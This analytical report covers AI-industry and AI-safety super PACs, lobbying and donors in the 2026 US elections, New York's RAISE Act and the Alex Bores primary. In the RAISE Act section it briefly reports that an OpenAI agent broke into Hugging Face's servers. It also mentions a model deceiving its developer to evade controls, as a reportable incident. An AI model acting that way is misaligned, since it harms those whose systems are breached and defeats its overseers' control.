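Leading the Future and Fairshake share people as well as methods. Vlasto was a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake when he helped launch Leading the Future, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center describes AI donors on both sides as closely following crypto's example.

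The crypto example may not transfer well to AI. Few voters gave crypto regulation much weight when judging politicians in 2024, so a candidate could accept the industry's help without losing support. Voters care more about AI, and many dislike it. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll, and people may overstate how much such knowledge would change their vote. Even so, several advocacy groups thought the issue strong enough to publicly ask Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support. Crypto's approach had also become less reliable by November 2026, when only 22 percent of the general-election money from Fairshake's Republican affiliate backed winners, according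 to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026).

### What the advertisements say

Given what voters think of AI, the network has good reason to advertise about other subjects. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 elections and found that the AI groups' advertisements often didn't mention AI.

Leading the Future's super PACs also changed their messages to suit the audience. In Utah, Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Democrat, as someone who had "fought back against MAGA." In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior." Leading the Future paid for both advertisements. The safety network's super PACs did the same in Texas, running advertisements for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred that took opposite positions on Trump. None of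 these four advertisements mentioned AI.

The analysis covers online video but not television or mail advertising. Local reporting is consistent with its findings, though. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission, the largest AI-related spender in Texas by mid-March, left AI out of its advertising for Gober. The early advertisement against Bores was an exception because it directly attacked his AI law.

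When an advertisement doesn't mention AI, the election result is very weak evidence of what voters think about AI regulation. A voter who chose Gober for his support of Trump has expressed no opinion on state safety laws. But the winner and other politicians know who paid for the advertisements.

### How a fund can deter without spending

An election fund can influence legislators it never attacks. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan called this the "iceberg theory" of campaign contributions. In their model, an interest group offers money to candidates who support its policy and threatens to help the opponents of those who don't. If the threat works, the group doesn't have to carry it out, so its spending reflects only part of its influence. Chamon and Kaplan offered this as one reason interest groups spend so little compared with what government decisions are worth to them.

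The threat works only if legislators believe that the group has the money, will spend it against them and can do real damage. Leading the Future encouraged them to believe that it would spend the money. When it began advertising against Bores, Vlasto said Bores "just happened to be first, but he's not the last", as quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*.

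The threat to each legislator shrinks as more legislators sponsor AI safety bills. Suppose a group has $100 million and a serious attack costs $8 million, so it can pay for 12 attacks. If 30 legislators sponsor such bills, and each is equally likely to be a target, the risk to each is at most 12 in 30, or 40 percent. With 120 sponsors, it is at most 10 percent. The risk could be lower because the group may keep some money back or spend it on supporting allies.

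| Illustration | Attacks the fund can afford | Sponsors | Highest risk to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million fund, $8 million per attack | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| Same fund, more sponsors | 12 | 120 | 10% |
| A rival's spending raises the cost to $16 million | 6 | 30 | 20% |

The numbers are invented but close to the network's. The $75.8 million that its three super PACs reported raising would pay for nine such attacks, giving each of 30 sponsors a risk of up to 30 percent. Attacks on state legislators would cost much less than $8 million each, so the same money could threaten many more of them.

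In practice, some legislators face more risk than others. A group that wants to set an example will probably choose a bill's lead sponsor or someone in a close race. The first legislator to sign on may be almost certain to become a target, while the hundredth is in little danger. Legislators may therefore each wait for someone else to go first, even when they would all be safer as part of a large group.

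Once a group spends $8 million attacking one legislator, it cannot use that money to threaten the others. If it attacks all 12, it has nothing left until its donors give again. Any money it saves can also be used as a threat in the next election. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million shortly before the November 2026 elections.

A failed attack weakens the network's threat by more than the money lost, because other legislators may come to think attacks are less likely to succeed. Suppose legislators see a 40 percent risk of being attacked and expect half of all attacks to succeed. Their risk of losing a seat to an attack is then 20 percent. If a sponsor survives a well-publicized attack and the others lower their estimate of the success rate from a half to a quarter, that risk drops to 10 percent, although the fund has barely shrunk. A successful attack has the opposite effect,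 and Bores did lose his primary. His defeat would frighten other legislators less if they thought he had lost for other reasons, or that the network could not afford to spend as much on them.

A rival fund weakens the threat by defending the sponsors under attack. If its spending forces the first group to pay $16 million to do the same damage, that group can afford six attacks instead of 12. The rival can do this with less than $100 million because it can wait to see which sponsors are attacked and spend only on them, as long as it can raise the money before the election.

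## The money behind safety advocacy

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First Action in late 2025 as a rival fund. In June 2026, the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, exceeding its first goal of $50 million. A quarter of the total had arrived in the previous ten days, which the organizers attributed to anger at the industry network's attacks on candidates who favor regulation. With the announcement, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

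The nonprofit handles policy campaigns, and three super PACs do the election work. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First mostly collects money for the other two. In its FEC filing for April to June 2026, Public First reported receiving $3.4 million, sending $3.3 million to other committees, and doing no election advertising of its own.

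Besides opposing preemption, Public First Action wants to give whistleblowers legal protection and require developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing, The Texas Tribune reported. Not all the candidates it helps share these aims. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who told the Tribune that she favored uniform national rules and wanted to help enact President Trump's AI framework, which would stop states from regulating AI development. In the Florida governor's race, the group ran advertisements for Byron Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to preemption, while the industry network was also backing him, according to Jenkins. A safety PAC's support is therefore weak evidence of how a politician will vote on safety law.

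### Anthropic's gifts and their limits

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift in February and listed the policies it expected the group to promote: transparency from frontier developers, a federal framework that would override state laws only if it was stronger, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. The announcement did not mention any limit on how the group could use the money. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and confirmed that neither gift could go toward elections. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that the ban covers federal, state and local races.

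The restriction probably had little effect on the group. In June, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond the first $20 million, so about $60 million of the $80 million had come from other donors. By the end of September, the nonprofit had passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, its biggest outlet for election spending, according to Transformer's tracker. Even counting several million more for Republicans, the group had far more unrestricted money than its super PACs used.

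Outsiders can't easily check whether the group kept to the restriction, because Anthropic's money can't be told apart from other money in a bank account.

The restriction also applies only to the company's money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million in May to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). Six of the committee's eight named donors that quarter, including Amodei, worked at Anthropic, and together they gave $3.15 million, or 93 percent of what it raised. The rest came from a Google DeepMind engineer, who gave $250,000, an OpenAI employee, who gave $5,000, and unnamed small donors, who gave $250 in total.

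In April, Anthropic also set up an ordinary PAC, AnthroPAC, which employees fund and which gives to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, has recently begun donating to Republican causes, as Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*. These donations are not necessarily meant to advance safety law, since a company in repeated disputes with a Republican administration has other reasons to seek Republican support.

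### The unnamed donors

Public First Action asks AI companies to be transparent but does not name its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* made this criticism in spring 2026, and it carries some weight because the publication is not hostile to AI safety. By then the nonprofit had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift for elections, so all of that money must have come from donors voters could not identify.

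The sum has since grown a good deal. By the end of September, the nonprofit had given Jobs and Democracy $15.4 million, about three quarters of what the super PAC had raised. By contrast, Leading the Future and its sister super PACs get their money from donors named in federal filings, so voters can find out that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans paid for an advertisement.

The group declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. Its spokesperson told Transformer that Public First Action was amplifying the public's call for safeguards in an election that its opponents were "trying to buy", which doesn't answer the criticism. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 under his own name, said that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard." It is standard in Washington, but the group presents itself as more transparent than the norm.

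The group could have offered better defenses of donor secrecy. Disclosure by AI developers is meant to reveal dangers to the public, while disclosure by donors is meant to prevent corruption, and someone can consistently care more about the first. Some donors may also fear losing their jobs at companies that oppose regulation. After OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other critics, a donor could reasonably worry about becoming the subject of a subpoena. But employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave openly to Public First, so not every donor needs secrecy.

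The industry network is also less open than the comparison suggests. By October its federal super PACs had reported raising $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed, about $59 million less than the total the network had announced in April. The public knows who pays for Leading the Future's election advertising but much less about who funds the rest of its campaign, because Build American AI doesn't name its donors either.

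### Philanthropy and the older safety groups

Safety advocates had wealthy backers long before they had super PACs. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023 to the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later co-sponsored SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, received cryptocurrency that Politico valued at about $660 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, in 2021.

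Opponents of regulation often point to such donors, and Leading the Future's directors made a similar case when they called the other side a "vast force." The charge is true but incomplete. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was financing a program that placed AI fellows in congressional offices, and Buterin's gift alone was worth more than twice what the two election networks together say they have raised.

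However, little of that wealth can go to elections and lobbying, where the industry spends its political money. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are charities, and American charities may not support or oppose candidates. A charity that opts for the tax code's fixed lobbying limits can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however rich it is. Much of the philanthropic money has gone to research, training and conferences.

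This is one reason the movement lobbies through separate groups such as the Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Carson also leads. These groups may lobby as much as they like, but their donors get no tax deduction. Some are very small; Encode, for example, has a staff of three.

The named donors to the safety super PACs fit the industry's description too. Most are well-paid AI researchers, and almost none are small donors. Transformer linked several to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. But the industry network gets nearly all its money from one firm and one couple, so its supporters are in a weak position to object to wealthy donors. Both networks rely on a few rich donors, but the industry network's donors hold large stakes in companies that regulation would constrain, while the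 safety network's donors either have no such stake or, in Anthropic's case, have a stake in a company that asks for regulation.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives started in June 2026, has a broader base of support. Its website lists union members, progressives and safety researchers among its backers. It has also received money from current and former OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. By August it had spent only $285,000 on the New York primary, so its broader base has not yet brought in much money.

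### The resource gap by channel

The size of the industry's spending lead depends heavily on the channel. The lobbying figures in the table are the companies' own reported totals. Anthropic represents the safety side because it spends more on lobbying than any other organization known to ask for frontier safety rules.

| Channel | Industry side | Safety side | Industry's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | About $33 million (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI) | About $3.5 million (Anthropic) | 9 to 1 |
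| Funds raised, as each network announced them | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June, plus $20 million in July | 1.4 to 1 |
| Funds raised by federal super PACs, from filings | $80.8 million | About $28 million | 3 to 1 |
| Spending on federal candidates, 2025–2026 | At least $37 million | $23–26 million | About 1.5 to 1 |
| State elections | $65 million planned by Meta alone | Some advertising | Very large |
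| Standing policy staff | 324 lobbyists at six companies, including Anthropic | Three full-time staff at Encode in 2025 | Very large |

The industry's lead is most secure in lobbying. The safety nonprofits lobby too, but even if they spent as much as Anthropic does, the ratio would still be nearly 5 to 1 in the industry's favor. Both figures include much lobbying on other subjects. Staff numbers are harder to compare, because Encode is only one group and the Action Fund and ARI also have employees. Even so, the nonprofits would need a few hundred lobbyists between them to match the companies, and lobbyists are useful between elections, when committees rewrite bills.

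The two networks were much closer in election spending. Citation Needed counted $37.3 million in independent expenditures by the industry network as of October, and its page on the safety network, *Public First*, gives $23.3 million. The table shows a range because Transformer's figures for Jobs and Democracy are about $2.5 million higher than Citation Needed's, mainly because their figures for the New York primary differ.

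Neither figure is complete. Public First Action reportedly put $3 million behind Scott Wiener in October, but he is not among the candidates that Jobs and Democracy supported, so that money must have gone through another channel. The industry's total may leave out some of its last-minute advertising. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 seats. The two networks account for roughly four fifths of that.

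The safety side outspent the industry network in the most expensive race, the New York primary, by $13.2 million to about $8.1 million, according to Citation Needed. Allied committees spent nearly $6 million more in support of the safety side's candidate, Alex Bores. This race explains much of the apparent near-parity between the two networks. In all other races, the industry network spent about $29 million, almost three times the safety network's total of about $10 million. The safety network can match the industry's spending on a single candidate, but its super PACs had too little money to do so in several races at once. Jobs and Democracy had only $670,000 left at the end of September.

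Defending Our Values might have done more if the nonprofit Public First Action had released more money. Public First Action reported having over $50 million in April, before its June surge, and in July it announced $15 million to support a dozen Republicans in Congress. By October, Defending Our Values had spent $7.4 million over the whole cycle. The rest may have gone into issue advertisements, which often escape federal reporting, or the group may not have spent it. Announcing a sum is a promise to spend it, and such promises are useful to a group that wants legislators to feel protected.

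Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First Action doesn't have to disclose its reserve, so it's unclear which group had more left.

In state politics, Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million in 2026. Meta and Google also created California Leads, a $10 million fund for legislative candidates in California, where Wiener wrote his bills. The safety network has nothing on this scale for state elections, although most of the laws it wants to protect came from state legislatures. It may not need to match Meta's spending, because many of Meta's preferred candidates were probably going to win anyway. But safety advocates in Sacramento or Austin can offer a nervous legislator far less financial protection than advocates in Washington can.

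### Relying on one AI company

Anthropic's two gifts make up at most two fifths of what Public First Action says it has raised, so the group's own figures don't support Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by the company. The group is itself responsible for that impression, since Anthropic is the nonprofit's only publicly known donor. Its dependence on Anthropic could still be greater than two fifths, because if the unnamed donors resemble the named ones, many of them work at Anthropic and their ability to give depends on the company's success.

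Critics see this as one company's political operation. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI", along with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, and includes its gifts in the more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to influence the 2026 elections. In the critics' view, safety rules would benefit Anthropic because it already does much of what they would require, while its competitors would have to catch up. Its support for export controls is open to the same suspicion because the controls hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic, though they may also protect national security.

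Anthropic answers that the policies mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should exempt smaller developers. Its later demands make the purely commercial explanation harder to believe. In July it called for independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block releases that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Because Anthropic has some of the most capable models in the world, it would be among the first to have a release blocked. It might still gain if the same rule stopped a less careful rival from overtaking it, but it would be putting its own business at risk.

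Advocates' independence is tested when they disagree with Anthropic, as they did when Anthropic pressed Wiener to weaken SB 1047. Encode and the Action Fund had sponsored the bill in its stronger form. An organization that depended on Anthropic for its budget would have found it harder to resist those amendments, even without a threat from Anthropic, because its staff would have been thinking about next year's grant.

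Groups funded by other sources can disagree with Anthropic more openly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and in 2025 it organized a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Anthropic could not accept either demand without giving up much of its business. Groups can't spend the older philanthropic money on election advertisements, but they use it to employ people who can criticize Anthropic without risking their jobs.

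## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against its sponsor

Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, got the RAISE Act through New York's legislature in June 2025. It passed by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *New York RAISE Act*. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) recounts that Bores had already made concessions, working on drafts with contacts in the AI industry and dropping a requirement for outside audits. A friend who had founded a startup warned him that these people were not his friends.

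The bill that passed was still closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, whatever its revenue. These companies would have had to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

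The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model that committed a crime without meaningful human involvement. The state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

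### Pressure on the governor

New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it, as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains. The RAISE Act's opponents therefore had six months to focus their lobbying on Governor Kathy Hochul, who was preparing to run for reelection.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a lobbying campaign for a veto of the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated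 their lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), said opponents had spent "millions". That could be true of the companies' total spending in Albany, but much of that money probably went toward other bills too.

The trade group NetChoice made the most serious legal argument in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025). It pointed out that a federal appeals court had treated a California law as compelled speech because the law made websites give opinions about their own potential harms. A law that makes developers describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm could also be treated as compelled speech. But the objection applies almost as well to SB 53 and to the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul eventually signed.

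The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members included Hugging Face, called the bill "unworkable" in a letter to legislators, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. A year later, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers.

Hochul raised money from both sides. The American Prospect reported that the trade association Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, the investor who gave $500,000 to Think Big, held fundraisers for her. San Francisco Public Press reported that Leading the Future donated to her campaign. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her that brought in $250,000.

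On December 9, 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with language nearly identical to SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) confirmed. Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores the same week, more than six months before his primary. One person who had seen Hochul's changes told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports that Bores also took the advertisement as a message to the governor. Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations don't affect government decisions.

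Hochul had other reasons to copy California. SB 53 had become law in September as a compromise that the large developers could accept, and she promoted the advantage of a common standard for the two states. Lapowsky's sources also said that she went further than Tech:NYC had asked, which suggests that she was not simply following the local industry's requests, though she may have made a low opening offer to leave room for bargaining. Industry pressure probably affected the outcome, but nobody outside her office can tell how much the super PAC added to months of ordinary lobbying.

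### What Hochul signed

Hochul first treated her proposal as a final offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After ten days of negotiation, she agreed to a somewhat stronger text and signed the bill on December 19. The legislature then replaced the original wording with the agreed text in a second bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which she signed in March 2026.

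| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Companies with over $100 million in training compute costs | Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
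| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if compute cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |

The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but fewer events now count as incidents. The original bill counted a model's unrequested behavior, or the theft of its weights, if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, theft or loss of control generally counts only if someone dies or is injured. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby raises the risk of catastrophe.

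The original bill would also have taken effect sooner, 90 days after it became law, or around March 2026. OpenAI would then probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face to New York within 72 hours. Enforcement of the final law starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

The sponsors got some things that California lacks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers, will enforce the law and can add reporting requirements without another vote in the legislature. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the law lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California.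 The industry won on the question both sides cared about most, which was whether the state could forbid the release of a dangerous model.

### Leading the Future's first target

In September 2025 Representative Jerrold Nadler announced his retirement from New York's 12th district, which covers the Upper East and Upper West Sides and midtown Manhattan. The district is one of the richest in the country and one of the most Democratic, so the winner of the Democratic primary would almost certainly win the seat. It also has many journalists, which made it a good place to attack a candidate publicly. Bores entered the race, and in November Leading the Future named him as its first target.

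Josh Vlasto, who helps run the group, wanted to present Bores as an "outlier" from a "doomer" movement. The December advertisement called his law a threat to innovation and jobs and showed Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive imprisoned for fraud, in an orange jumpsuit. Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to effective altruism, and the advertisement cited a newspaper report that effective altruism supporters had attended the fundraiser for Hochul.

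The next advertisement dropped the subject of AI and claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Bores had worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data company with an ICE contract. The advertisement came out while ICE raids and a fatal shooting by ICE agents in Minnesota were leading the news. Leading the Future spent $1 million on it, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the industry network's backers. Bores had helped lead Palantir's federal partnerships, but he said that he never worked on the ICE contract and that he quit because of it. He sent Leading the Future a cease-and-desist letter.

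Vlasto called the subject "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary. Adam Billen of Encode thought the two advertisements worked together, with politicians learning from the first what had angered the group and from the second how it would respond.

### The money for and against Bores

Days after Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action in February 2026, the safety network released an advertisement saying "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Three other groups joined later. Dream NYC had started with a very large donation from one Anthropic employee. You Can Push Back belonged to Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, who told Newsday (2026) that he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. Guardrails Alliance joined in the last weeks with a much smaller budget.

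Published totals differ mostly because they count different groups. Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big spent $8.15 million against Bores. The safety network spent about $13 million to support him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Adding spending by Dream NYC and You Can Push Back brings the support to $19.4 million. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the same total, citing Transformer. The day before the vote, Michigan Public reported more than $15 million, a low count of AI money on both sides that could easily be mistaken for the amount spent on Bores's behalf.

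Headlines described the race as Anthropic against OpenAI, though neither company is known to have paid for the advertisements.

Spending unrelated to AI helps explain the result. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million promoting Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman who had once worked for Nadler. AI groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. But Think Big's attacks and the Bloomberg-backed group's support for Lasher together came to about $18 million, almost as much as the AI groups spent supporting Bores.

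### Polls and the result

Both AI networks gave Transformer their own polls in March, and *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported very different results. Public First Action's poll had Bores narrowly ahead with 20 percent, while Leading the Future's had him third with 11. A poll commissioned by the candidate George Conway, apparently the one in GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), also put Bores at 11 percent. Groups usually release polls that suit them, so the later surveys by organizations without a candidate are more trustworthy. These are Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026), which ArcaMax says was for the television station WPIX, and AARP's *2026 Midterm Election Poll New York CD12 Annotated Questionnaire* (2026).

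The table gives percentages, including those in Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026).

| Poll | Who paid | Bores | Lasher | Jack Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, early March | Apparently Conway's campaign | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| Public First Action, March | Public First Action | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Leading the Future, March | Leading the Future | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 |
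| Hart Research, March | Unclear | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 |
| Emerson, May | WPIX | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| AARP, 2026 | AARP | 21 | 32 | 9 | 13 |
| Primary, June 23 | – | 35 | 39 | 11 | 6 |

Lasher won by about four points with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

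### Why Bores lost

Lasher would have been a strong candidate without any AI money. He had the endorsements of Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg, and prediction markets had him well ahead in March, when some polls put him in single digits. The leading candidates agreed on most issues, which tends to make endorsements and personal ties matter more. AI was also a minor concern for most voters. Rogelberg cites a national survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance faster than any other issue.

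These local advantages are the best-supported explanation, but the margin was small enough that the attacks could have decided the race. Bores would have won without them if they moved just over 2 percent of voters from him to Lasher. Eight million dollars of advertising about ICE could plausibly do that in a Manhattan primary. NOTUS counted the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Asked for comment, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

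Nathan Calvin of Encode argued in the same article that the campaign had backfired. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. The Hart poll gives this some support, since Bores led Lasher by 38 percent to 24 among voters who knew all four main candidates. But these were probably the most attentive voters, and they may have liked him for reasons other than the attacks.

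Bores's rise in the polls is weaker evidence that the attacks helped him than it appears. In Leading the Future's March poll, Bores had 11 percent and Lasher had 6. They finished with 35 and 39 percent, respectively, so Lasher gained more even though no AI group had drawn attention to him. Many voters were undecided in March, and most of them were going to choose a candidate eventually. The attacks clearly helped Bores raise money, since Larsen and the safety network both got involved in response. It is unclear whether the attention and extra money outweighed the damage from the ICE advertisements.

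The money may also have hurt him. Schlossberg said in a debate that Bores was "in the pocket of big tech", and Lasher said he could regulate AI better because no big AI company was backing him, as NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) reports. The charge was awkward for Bores, whose main argument was that he had stood up to the industry. But no published poll shows that it changed votes, and it seems unlikely that $19 million of favorable advertising did him more harm than good.

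The safety network failed in its aim of showing that it could protect a sponsor under attack. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that the network had wanted to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Brad Carson, who helps lead the network, had prepared for a loss. He told Newsday, "We win either way", because Lasher was also good on AI, and he told NOTUS that even a narrow defeat would prove there was support for regulation. Carson was probably right about how Lasher would vote. But Lasher campaigned mainly on housing and the cost of living, and a member who only votes for AI bills helps advocates less than one who writes them.

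### Whether other politicians took the warning

Bores's defeat alone is weak evidence that attacks work, because he was one of eight candidates and would probably have lost even if Leading the Future had ignored him. A person familiar with AI groups' spending predicted the strategy months earlier: "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory." Legislators in safe seats can infer little from his loss about the risk to their own seats.

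The group spent $8 million against the RAISE Act's lead sponsor in the Assembly and nothing comparable against the co-sponsor who beat him. Legislators could reasonably conclude that voting for such a bill, or even co-sponsoring it, is fairly safe but that leading it is risky. That would fit the deterrence model, in which the first person to step forward takes most of the risk.

Some legislators were worried well before the vote. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative then running for her state's Senate, belongs to a group of about 20 legislators across the country who work on technology and keep in touch. "We're all pretty nervous," she said in early 2026, adding that the attention had made them want to help each other more. Her remarks don't show what the legislators did afterward. To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to find the bills that nobody introduced, or at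 least compare how often legislators with plans for higher office sponsored frontier safety bills before and after the attack on Bores. The number of state AI bills kept rising in 2026, but that doesn't show whether legislators were deterred, because many of those bills have nothing to do with frontier developers.

If the campaign against Bores deterred anyone in New York, it was most likely Hochul. She had to decide on the bill that December, she was facing an election, and she proposed removing its strictest provisions the same week the first advertisement appeared. By mid-February Leading the Future had spent about $1.3 million against Bores, most of it on the later Palantir advertisement, so the December one probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars. If it influenced her even slightly, it may have helped the industry more than the millions of dollars spent afterward.

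## The November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026, and most of the Republicans whom AI groups had supported in close races lost. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, by White's count, but most of it went to primaries months earlier.

### Where the $79 million went

The industry and safety networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. Of that, $21.3 million went to the New York primary that Alex Bores lost.

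The Bores race also explains why AI money seems to have favored Democrats. White found that $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. AI groups of all kinds spent about $27.5 million for and against Bores, all of which counted as helping Democrats because the race was a Democratic primary. Without that spending, the split would be roughly $23 million for Democrats and $29 million for Republicans.

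The networks spent far less on the general election. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on it by October 26. Its final total was about $10 million, mostly for candidates in safe seats, according to Stan.

Sledge combined FEC spending records with independent ratings of how competitive each race was and found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That is $3 million to $4 million, depending on whether the total covers the two networks or every AI group. The figure leaves out issue advertising by nonprofits and, because he published it five days before the vote, some late spending. But Leading the Future's last few million dollars could not have raised the share much.

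White's much higher figure of 72 percent instead measures the share of all crypto and AI money that went to competitive contests, including primaries. The New York primary and the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska, where most of the money came from crypto, account for almost 60 percent of that competitive spending.

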